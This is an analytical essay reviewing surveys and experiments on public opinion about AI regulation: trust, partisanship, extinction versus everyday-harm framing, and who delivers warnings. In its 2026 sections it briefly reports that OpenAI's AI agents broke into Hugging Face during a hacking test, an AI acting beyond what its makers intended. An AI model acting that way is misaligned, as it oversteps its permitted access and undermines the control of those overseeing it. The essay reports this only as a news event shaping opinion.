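People who trust AI companies understandably see less need to restrain them. People who trusted the government usually trusted the companies too, and before any adjustment they were less keen on slowing AI down. Trust in government went with more support for slowing AI only in comparisons between people with equal trust in the companies and the technology. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. The finding may mostly mean that people want regulation when they think it can work.

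This makes the changes Pew found between 2024 and 2026 harder to interpret, because Democrats lost confidence in both the government and AI companies. Going by Bullock and colleagues' results, distrust of the companies should have raised Democrats' support for restrictions while distrust of the government lowered it.

How risky people thought AI was predicted their support for restrictions better than any kind of trust did. A person whose sense of risk was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and 1 point higher on support for bans, on scales from 1 to 7. However, one risk question was about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and one ban question was about outlawing AI smarter than humans. Because these questions are so closely related, the strong link explains little about why people see AI as risky.

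In another survey, of 981 American adults, trust was the strongest predictor of people's opinions of AI, ahead of their media use, their knowledge and how they coped with feeling threatened (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025, *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*). People who trusted AI companies and science were more positive about AI. Those who knew more about science were more negative, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for the public's doubts.

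The pattern extends to Latin America. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) sorted people there into four groups and found that those with little trust in the government and the courts worried most about losing jobs to AI. The differences were small but appeared in every survey from 2017 to 2023.

However, a larger study found no link between trust and support for regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI "requires regulation" (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table compares their results with those of Bullock and colleagues.

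| Who is more supportive? | Slowing AI (US, 2023) | Banning advanced AI (US, 2023) | Regulating AI (seven countries, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Women | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| People with higher incomes | No clear difference | Yes | Yes |
| People with more education | No clear difference | No clear difference | Yes |
| Conservatives | No clear difference | Yes | No clear difference |
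| People who see AI as risky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the disagreement about trust. Someone who trusts OpenAI can easily agree that AI requires regulation, because "regulation" can mean anything from a label on a chatbot to a ban. That person would find it harder to support stopping the company's work.

The demographic differences in the American survey were small. Factors such as gender, age and income explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in answers. Adding trust raised this to 20% to 28%. The age difference may also have shrunk since 2023. Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, especially young adults.

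### What people in different countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which they showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

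People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first. That figure understates the preference, because the aim could not affect the choice in the roughly 43% of pairs where both proposals shared it. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
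|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

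The two countries that lead in AI are the only ones where people did not favour international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there are protecting a national advantage. This is plausible, but with only two such countries, other things they have in common could explain the result equally well.

Views of AI in general vary even more. In an older Pew survey of 20 economies, the share of people who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% to 85%, according to Rice and Wu's *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*. That range is far wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans in any of the American polls on AI's effects.

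### Left and right outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to support government regulation more than people on the right did, but they found no such difference, either in the experiment or in general support for regulation. This is the best evidence that AI is not a left-right issue everywhere.

The result combines all seven countries, so it does not rule out a left-right divide in particular ones. Americans made up only a seventh of the respondents. If the left were keener on regulation in one country and the right in another, the differences could cancel out. The researchers also measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. An American can hold moderate views on all three and still follow a party's lead on AI.

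Other studies have found that left and right disagree about AI, especially about regulation or jobs. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews such studies and notes that the pattern depends on the country. In the survey by Borwein, Magistro and their colleagues, American Republicans were much less supportive than other Americans of higher social spending for people who lose work to AI, while Canadian conservatives were only slightly less supportive than other Canadians. People outside the United States may therefore agree across the political spectrum that AI needs rules but disagree, though less than Americans do, about who should pay for its effects.

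### What could end agreement among American legislators

Democratic and Republican politicians in America at first had similar levels of concern about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation to looser oversight. These percentages are rough, because only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and only about 43 of those who did were Democrats.

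The researchers also followed four pieces of legislation through debates and votes. They identified four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

| Trigger | When the parties mostly agreed | When they divided |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secret software in Idaho's bail decisions, 2019 | Racial bias in Colorado's insurance prices, 2021 |
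| Policy tool | Telling job applicants in Illinois that AI would assess their interviews, 2019 | Making Illinois employers report applicants' race, 2021 |
| People taking part | Academics testifying on facial recognition in Colorado, 2022 | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups in Colorado, 2021 |
| Area of policy | Schools and policing together, Colorado, 2022 | Insurance and consumer protection, Colorado, 2021 |

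The Idaho case shows how politicians can avoid a divisive issue. The bill's supporters first argued that software used to assess defendants before trial could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor began to stress that nobody could see how the software worked. The legislature unanimously passed a version that opened the software to public inspection but no longer required proof that it was free of bias, the concern that had started the debate. Companies that insure bail had lobbied for the bill because the software threatened their business.

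Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunities for agreement have since narrowed. The evidence from 2026 supports this view most clearly on policy tools. Legislators who could agree on requiring notice to job applicants now face proposals to pause AI development or let an agency block the training of a model. These proposals raise the question of how much power government should have, which the parties already disagreed about in 2021.

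AI policy also now partly overlaps with subjects that divide the parties. Data centres have tied AI to energy and the environment, where party gaps are wide, although opposition to the data centres themselves has grown among both parties' supporters. Political leaders have also come to define the problem in more partisan terms. Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Either party can still take up the public's complaints about lost jobs and harm to children.

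The change in who takes part fits the theory less neatly. Jacobson and colleagues point out that AI companies and their critics now lobby in a far more organised way. But the main super PACs on each side support both Democrats and Republicans, so more money has not aligned each party with one side of the dispute.

### When worry does not change votes

In late 2024, nearly two-thirds of people in Germany, Italy and the United States wanted politicians to act on AI and automation, yet parties rarely campaigned on either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the three countries to find out why. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the technology from an invented politician, while others read nothing.

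The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people less willing to sign a petition, by 3 to 3.5 points, while the pessimistic one had no clear effect on willingness. The results were similar in all three countries and for people of different political views, though left and right may have held different opinions to begin with. About two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

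Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from raising the subject. That conclusion is too strong for pessimistic messages, which increased demand for action without making people less likely to sign. The invented politician also had no party, so voters had no party cue to follow, and the experiment cannot show what would happen if Trump or a leading Democrat made AI a central issue.

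The petitions do show how far stated concern can exceed action. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only around 3% of the sample did so when given a link at the end of the survey. Some may have skipped the link only because they wanted to finish the survey, but voting takes more effort than following a link.

For the same reason, polls that ask people whether AI would change their vote should be read with caution. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 71% of American voters called AI either "concerning" or "a big threat". The institute also found voters willing to reject candidates over the issue. It had campaigned against overriding state AI laws, though it tried to word its questions neutrally. A more basic problem is that a question about AI alone does not make people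 weigh AI against the cost of living, as an election does.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters worry about AI but only 50 consider it the most important issue. If 30 of those 50 already support the candidate who promises stricter rules, the issue can win that candidate at most 20 more votes from this group. Twenty votes could still decide a close race, but they are far fewer than a poll showing 70% concern would suggest.

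The importance voters give AI can also change much faster than their opinion of it. Ipsos' *America's AI Angst* predicts that an advance in AI that displaced a large number of workers would "almost immediately" make AI a dominant concern. Most voters already expect AI to destroy jobs, so they would not need to become more pessimistic for this to happen.

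## Experiments on what a warning says

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI made people more likely to want political action. People who warn about AI also have to choose which harm to describe, such as extinction, lost jobs or children's relationships with chatbots. Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about the other harms. Researchers have tested these choices with survey experiments.

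### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

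In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

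| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risks** | | | | |
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **Immediate harms** | | | | |
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
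| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would be expected to pass the 0.05 test by luck, so the two researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

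Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause one. The February difference is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale and the rest not changing. Concern about immediate harms also rose slightly in most cases, but only the February increase is clearly larger than chance would explain.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which critics would have predicted and which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment is the best check on it because it repeated the question with more people. The rating rose slightly in June, and the unadjusted P value implies a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore very unlikely among people like these, but a tiny one remains possible.

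People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since few things could matter more than the end of humanity. Many may have given extinction a lower score because they did not expect it to happen. The headline of the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is a little too strong, because finding the present risks more likely isn't quite the same as finding them more alarming.

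### Attention in newsrooms and legislatures

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by writing that he "was wrong". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, quotes his explanation. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, and distracting the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy. He had changed his mind about both more than a year earlier because he had seen campaigners on extinction and campaigners on bias benefit from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

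The experiments did not study coalitions, editors or legislators, whose time is much more limited than an individual's capacity to worry. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, eight of them about immediate harms. If it spends five of the ten on extinction, at most five remain for immediate harms, even if every member is as worried about them as before. The committee could avoid this by holding more hearings on AI, and it might well do so if warnings about extinction made the whole subject seem more urgent.

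The record from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of warnings about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with the immediate harms. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the summit still shows that one kind of risk can take up most of an event. Newspapers still have plenty of room for other harms, since existential risks rarely appeared in the North American coverage that Allaham and colleagues sampled.

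Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the distraction argument about companies and regulators. He writes that cigarette makers responded to unfavourable science by calling for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. An experiment on newspaper readers can't refute this, because the strategy could work on a few dozen officials without changing public opinion. To test it, researchers would have to compare what legislators did before and after such warnings and rule out other causes.

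The blogger argues that the damage runs in the opposite direction, because the word "safety" became so closely associated with concerns about bias that the Trump administration and many in Congress stopped listening to warnings about extinction. He gives no measurements, but the claim fits the theory of cue-taking, with "safety" as the cue. One of his readers pointed out that the paper's conclusion might not hold in reverse, since warnings about immediate harms might still lower concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had the groups needed to check this and have published their data, but their article estimates only the effects of headlines about catastrophe.

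### A sentence and an article

A text longer than a headline might have more effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, the earlier experiment with pictures of menacing film robots, used texts of one sentence each. One said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the other that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. The pictures alone made no clear difference.

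In May 2024, another American team tested mock news articles of just over 400 words on a panel of 3,165 people chosen to resemble the population. The favourable article described better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and personal tutoring. The unfavourable one described dangers in the same areas, such as pupils who never learn to write. The table shows how each article changed opinions, compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI.

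| Opinion, on a scale of 1 to 7 | After reading about benefits | After reading about risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

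The article about risks had at least twice the effect of the one about benefits. It also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, so a warning about AI may damage confidence in science in general. The risk article raised support for regulation much less than it lowered support for AI, possibly because many people already wanted regulation, which left less room for an increase.

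Some of these effects may be overestimated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this rule removed no one from it. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the other two. If impatient people view AI differently from patient ones, part of the difference from the control group comes from who was removed. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups of readers. Those groups differed by 0.91 points in their support for developing AI.

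The team left differences between groups of readers to later research, so the experiment doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans responded differently. It also can't show which danger caused the effect, because the article described several.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the use of AI, whereas the general article about AI's benefits had left support for regulation unchanged. Positive messages may reduce support for regulation only when they address a specific concern.

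### Which messages might move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared warnings about different harms. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

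Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, alongside different ones. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and the other three themes did worse, with existential risk last. The order varied somewhat between groups. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons, people aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality, and women to messages about children. The harm a campaign chooses to warn about could therefore give it a partisan audience, even if the campaign never mentions a party.

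In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract nevertheless says it did worst "across all demographics", and *From catastrophic to concrete*, a Centre for Future Generations web page about the paper, repeats this.

The scores are also relative. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as weakest from the number of times they picked it as strongest, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If 1,000 people see a message, and 300 call it the strongest and 200 the weakest, it scores +0.1. Every question produces one strongest and one weakest message, so the scores average about zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people. If 30% of people would sign a petition about jobs, 28% one about children and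 20% one about extinction, extinction would come last even though a fifth of people would sign.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. A better message about extinction might also have raised the average for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

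The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, all of which try to influence public opinion or policy. They want rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little reason to want extinction to come last in the test. But Seismic specialises in reaching the public and could benefit from a finding that campaigners should change their message, since it can help them do so. An independent team should therefore repeat the test.

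### Fear of death as an explanation

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid progress in AI hard to believe. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The third reason comes from terror management theory, a psychological theory of how people cope with knowing they will die. Under this theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they may avoid or reject the warning.

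The test did not measure whether a message had made respondents think of death, or whether the people it frightened most were the ones who rejected it. Trippenbach and colleagues say they inferred this explanation from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

The study's own results fit poorly with the idea that people avoid messages that remind them of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also such reminders, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which are not. In focus groups on the theme of children, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

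The lack of a personal connection explains the pattern better. Most people have had a job or know a child, and everyone knows that weapons kill, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Disbelief would also explain it, since participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential risks less likely than immediate harms. Others may believe the warning but see nothing useful to do about it. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking people how likely they thought each harm was, how much it frightened them and whether they thought a petition would help. The researcher could then test which answer best predicted their choices.

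### Concern and the will to act

In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines warning of catastrophe changed people's beliefs about the danger. In the message test, Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings about different dangers and found that people would do least about catastrophe. Both findings can be right because changing people's beliefs about a danger is different from getting them to act on it.

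Suppose a woman rates the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4 out of 10 and the chance of widespread job losses at 7. After she reads several headlines about extinction, her first rating rises to 4.3 and her second stays at 7. As in the Zurich experiments, the headlines have raised her concern about extinction without reducing her concern about jobs. If someone then shows her one message about each danger, she still picks jobs.

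Even the message test only asked respondents what would make them sign a petition, without giving them one to sign. Battiston and colleagues found that far fewer people sign than say they will. In the focus groups for the message-test paper, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Warnings about jobs, which did best in the test, may therefore produce more worry than campaigning.

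Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risks. Parents alarmed by chatbots might demand independent audits and safety tests before a model's release, and regulators could later use the same powers against greater dangers. But the paper acknowledges that a legislature might instead pass an age limit for chatbots and consider the matter closed. A campaign that needs people to care about extinction itself can't rely on this approach.

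### After the events of 2026

The message test took place nearly a year before Coxon's resignation, when Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly write that three years of warnings about extinction had produced no mass movement. They noted that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until news of Adam Raine's suicide spread in August 2025.

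The argument that the public ignores the risk of AI killing everyone is out of date. By September 2026, a warning about that risk had drawn 100 million views, and Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about future AI threatening human survival. Neither figure shows that such warnings now move people to act more than warnings about jobs do.

The researchers' theory gives a reason to expect some change. They argued that extinction lacks force because people have no experience to compare it with. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in was nothing like extinction, but it gave speakers a real case of AI doing something its makers had not intended.

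Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to such a story that July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel from moment to moment. The most successful argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with possible catastrophes. According to Engagious, this argument worked with men and women of both ideologies.

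The focus groups were too small to represent the country and met before the September warnings, but they suggest that campaigners may not need to choose between everyday harms and catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues tested each message separately, so they could not tell whether a warning about extinction does better when it follows one about children. If someone repeated their test today, jobs and children would probably still rank near the top, but it is much less certain that existential risk would still come last.

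### Repetition, video and an opponent's reply

Participants in the main experiments read short texts once and answered straight away. Outside an experiment, people may see the same warning every week, and the effect of this repetition depends on how quickly the effect of each exposure fades. Suppose one warning raises concern by 0.3 points and half of any increase fades within a week. Someone who sees a warning every week will eventually be about 0.6 points more concerned just after each one, twice the effect of a single exposure. If people instead grow tired of the warnings, the effect of a single exposure overstates the effect of repeated ones. Researchers could test which happens by sending the same people messages for several months.

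The participants also read the warnings, while much of the public watches them in video clips. Seeing and hearing the speaker may make a warning more moving, or make the speaker easier to dislike. The experiment with film robots used only still pictures, so it provides little evidence about video.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested the effect of longer exposure. They surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026 before and after an hour-long event on the case that AI will cause human extinction. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for the rest. One of Kestin's points was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they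 learn from human writing.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. The jump is large because people chose from broad ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer as before. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
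|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' result comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The larger pattern suggests that warnings have the most effect on people who have not heard the arguments before. If so, warnings should have less effect as the public becomes familiar with the arguments.

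The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey, and 89 answered both. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to skip the second survey, the real change was smaller than the one measured.

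Kestin raised objections only to test the argument, whereas in a public dispute Huang or Sacks would attack both the warning and the motives of the person giving it. None of the main experiments included such a reply. Researchers could measure its effect by randomly assigning people to see the warning, the reply, both or neither. If the warning raised concern by 0.3 points on its own but by only 0.1 when the reply followed, the reply would have cancelled two-thirds of the warning's effect.

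## Experiments on who gives the warning

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not the speaker, so their experiments cannot show whether people would react differently to Amodei than to a university professor. The public's response to the warnings of 2023 cannot show this either. Trippenbach and colleagues attributed that weak response to the subject, extinction, but different speakers might have drawn a stronger one.

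Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by keeping a warning's wording the same and changing the name attached to it. Few have done this with warnings about AI. Most of the evidence on messengers comes from trust polls, focus groups and experiments on related questions.

### Whom people say they trust

In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", the highest figure for any group. For the heads of AI companies, 13% trusted them "a lot" and 34% "not at all". The 13% leaves out people who trusted company heads "some", so comparing it with the 54% for scientists overstates the gap.

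The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans looking for guidance on AI safety trusted university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The institute has an interest in this result because academics and non-profit researchers are prominent among the signatories of its letters.

Many people also distrust leaders who offer reassurance. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 67% of Americans distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. Some of the 67% may expect job losses and would have rejected the statement whoever made it. The poll can't show how many, because it did not attribute the same statement to anyone else.

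*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) similarly does not isolate the effect of who gives a warning. In March and April, the firm recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud. One question quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. A majority did not, and several remarked on the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. But someone can distrust Musk to manage the risks and still believe his warning, so these answers don't show whether people believed it. Another question described Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs but credited it only to "an AI executive". Naming Amodei to a random half of the respondents and comparing the two groups' answers would have shown how much his name mattered.

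Trust in scientists may also depend on party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes AI as not polarised, but notes that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A 2025 study described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans had a more negative view of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, but that their views of AI scientists were less politicised. A scientist who warns about AI may therefore divide the parties less than one who warns about the climate.

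### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious came closer to testing messengers directly in its dial tests with conservatives and liberals. A firm can average the dial readings and plot them sentence by sentence, which shows where conservatives and liberals begin to react differently.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

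In the following weeks, more details emerged about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three names in the script with a simple account of the break-in. In new sessions on 13 and 20 August, the account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that dangers people had dismissed as fearmongering in July had become believable because there was now a real example.

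That is plausible, but Engagious changed several things at once. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. No control group heard the July script in August, so opinions may have shifted for other reasons.

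Even if the names and the break-in had been the only changes, the results would fit two different explanations. Suppose the July script persuaded 38% of conservatives and the August script 55%. The table shows two sets of invented effects, either of which would produce these figures.

| | If the break-in helped | If the names did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by a script with neither | 40% | 53% |
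| Effect of the three names | −2 | −15 |
| July script, with the names | 38% | 38% |
| Effect of the break-in | +15 | +2 |
| August script, with the break-in | 55% | 55% |

If mentioning the break-in helped, campaigners should talk about real incidents and need not worry much about whom they quote. If naming company heads did harm, campaigners should stop quoting them to conservatives. Engagious would have needed to test a script with neither element to find out which explanation is right.

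The groups were also small, and Engagious published no group sizes or scores. If two people in a group of ten changed their minds, the result would move by 20 percentage points, so the difference between July and August could be partly due to chance.

The conservatives' reaction is surprising because The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans had a better opinion of AI companies than Democrats did. People who like these companies may see less to fear in their products, and so find a warning harder to accept even from the company's own head. Or conservatives may have been less worried to begin with and would have resisted the argument from anybody. Engagious tested no other speaker, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

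Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in July supported the six policies in the script, which included requiring laboratories to report incidents. A messenger who fails to convince conservatives about extinction may therefore do little to reduce support for regulation. However, conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

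### Quotations without names

For a report published in January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples from Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Respondents read statements by five public figures in random order, without being told who had made them.

| Speaker (not shown) | What the statement said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
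| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

This table can't be used to rank messengers. Respondents weren't told that the Pope's statement was his, so the 60% measures only how they felt about his words. Those words are also easy to accept, since few people would object to moral judgement in engineers. Altman's statement was hopeful, so the 38% doesn't show how people respond when he warns about AI. Of the five statements, only Hawley's is plainly a warning, and it is about inequality and working people rather than extinction.

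Among the optimistic statements, Andreessen's divided people almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing, while only 18% disagreed with Altman's. People seem more willing to accept that AI will be useful to science than that they have a duty to build it.

The survey would make a good baseline for testing whether the messenger matters. Researchers could show the same statements to a second random group, this time with the speakers' names. They would need to compare the answers separately for each party. Suppose 44% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans agree with Hawley's words when they don't know who said them, and his name raises the Republican figure to 54% and lowers the Democratic one to 34%. The name has created a 20-point gap between the parties, but if they are the same size, the overall figure is still 44% and doesn't show the effect.

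### A candidate's party and position on AI

The institute also ran an experiment that did mention party. It asked each respondent about a candidate for Congress in their district, described at random as a Democrat or a Republican. It also randomly gave the candidate one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

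Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic candidates who supported liability for harm to children, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who did. Democrats strongly opposed candidates who took either of the other two positions. Republicans across the country were fairly neutral about such candidates, but in the states that Trump had won most easily, they opposed Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation.

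That last result is hard to explain with a simple version of cue theory. Trump had recently signed an executive order directing his officials to propose a national framework to replace state AI laws. If Republicans took their position on AI from him, a candidate who agreed with him should not have lost support in his safest states.

These results may be unreliable, however. The institute grouped the states by Trump's share of the vote only after noticing that Republicans in its chosen states differed from those elsewhere, which makes it more likely that the pattern is accidental. The analysis also split people into 36 groups (three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state), with an average of about 170 people in each. In a group that small, the difference between the shares who become more and less likely to support a candidate could easily be wrong by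 10 points. The groups in strongly Republican states were probably larger, because the institute sampled several of those states heavily.

The institute itself advises readers to take what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". The result also suits its campaign against overriding state laws.

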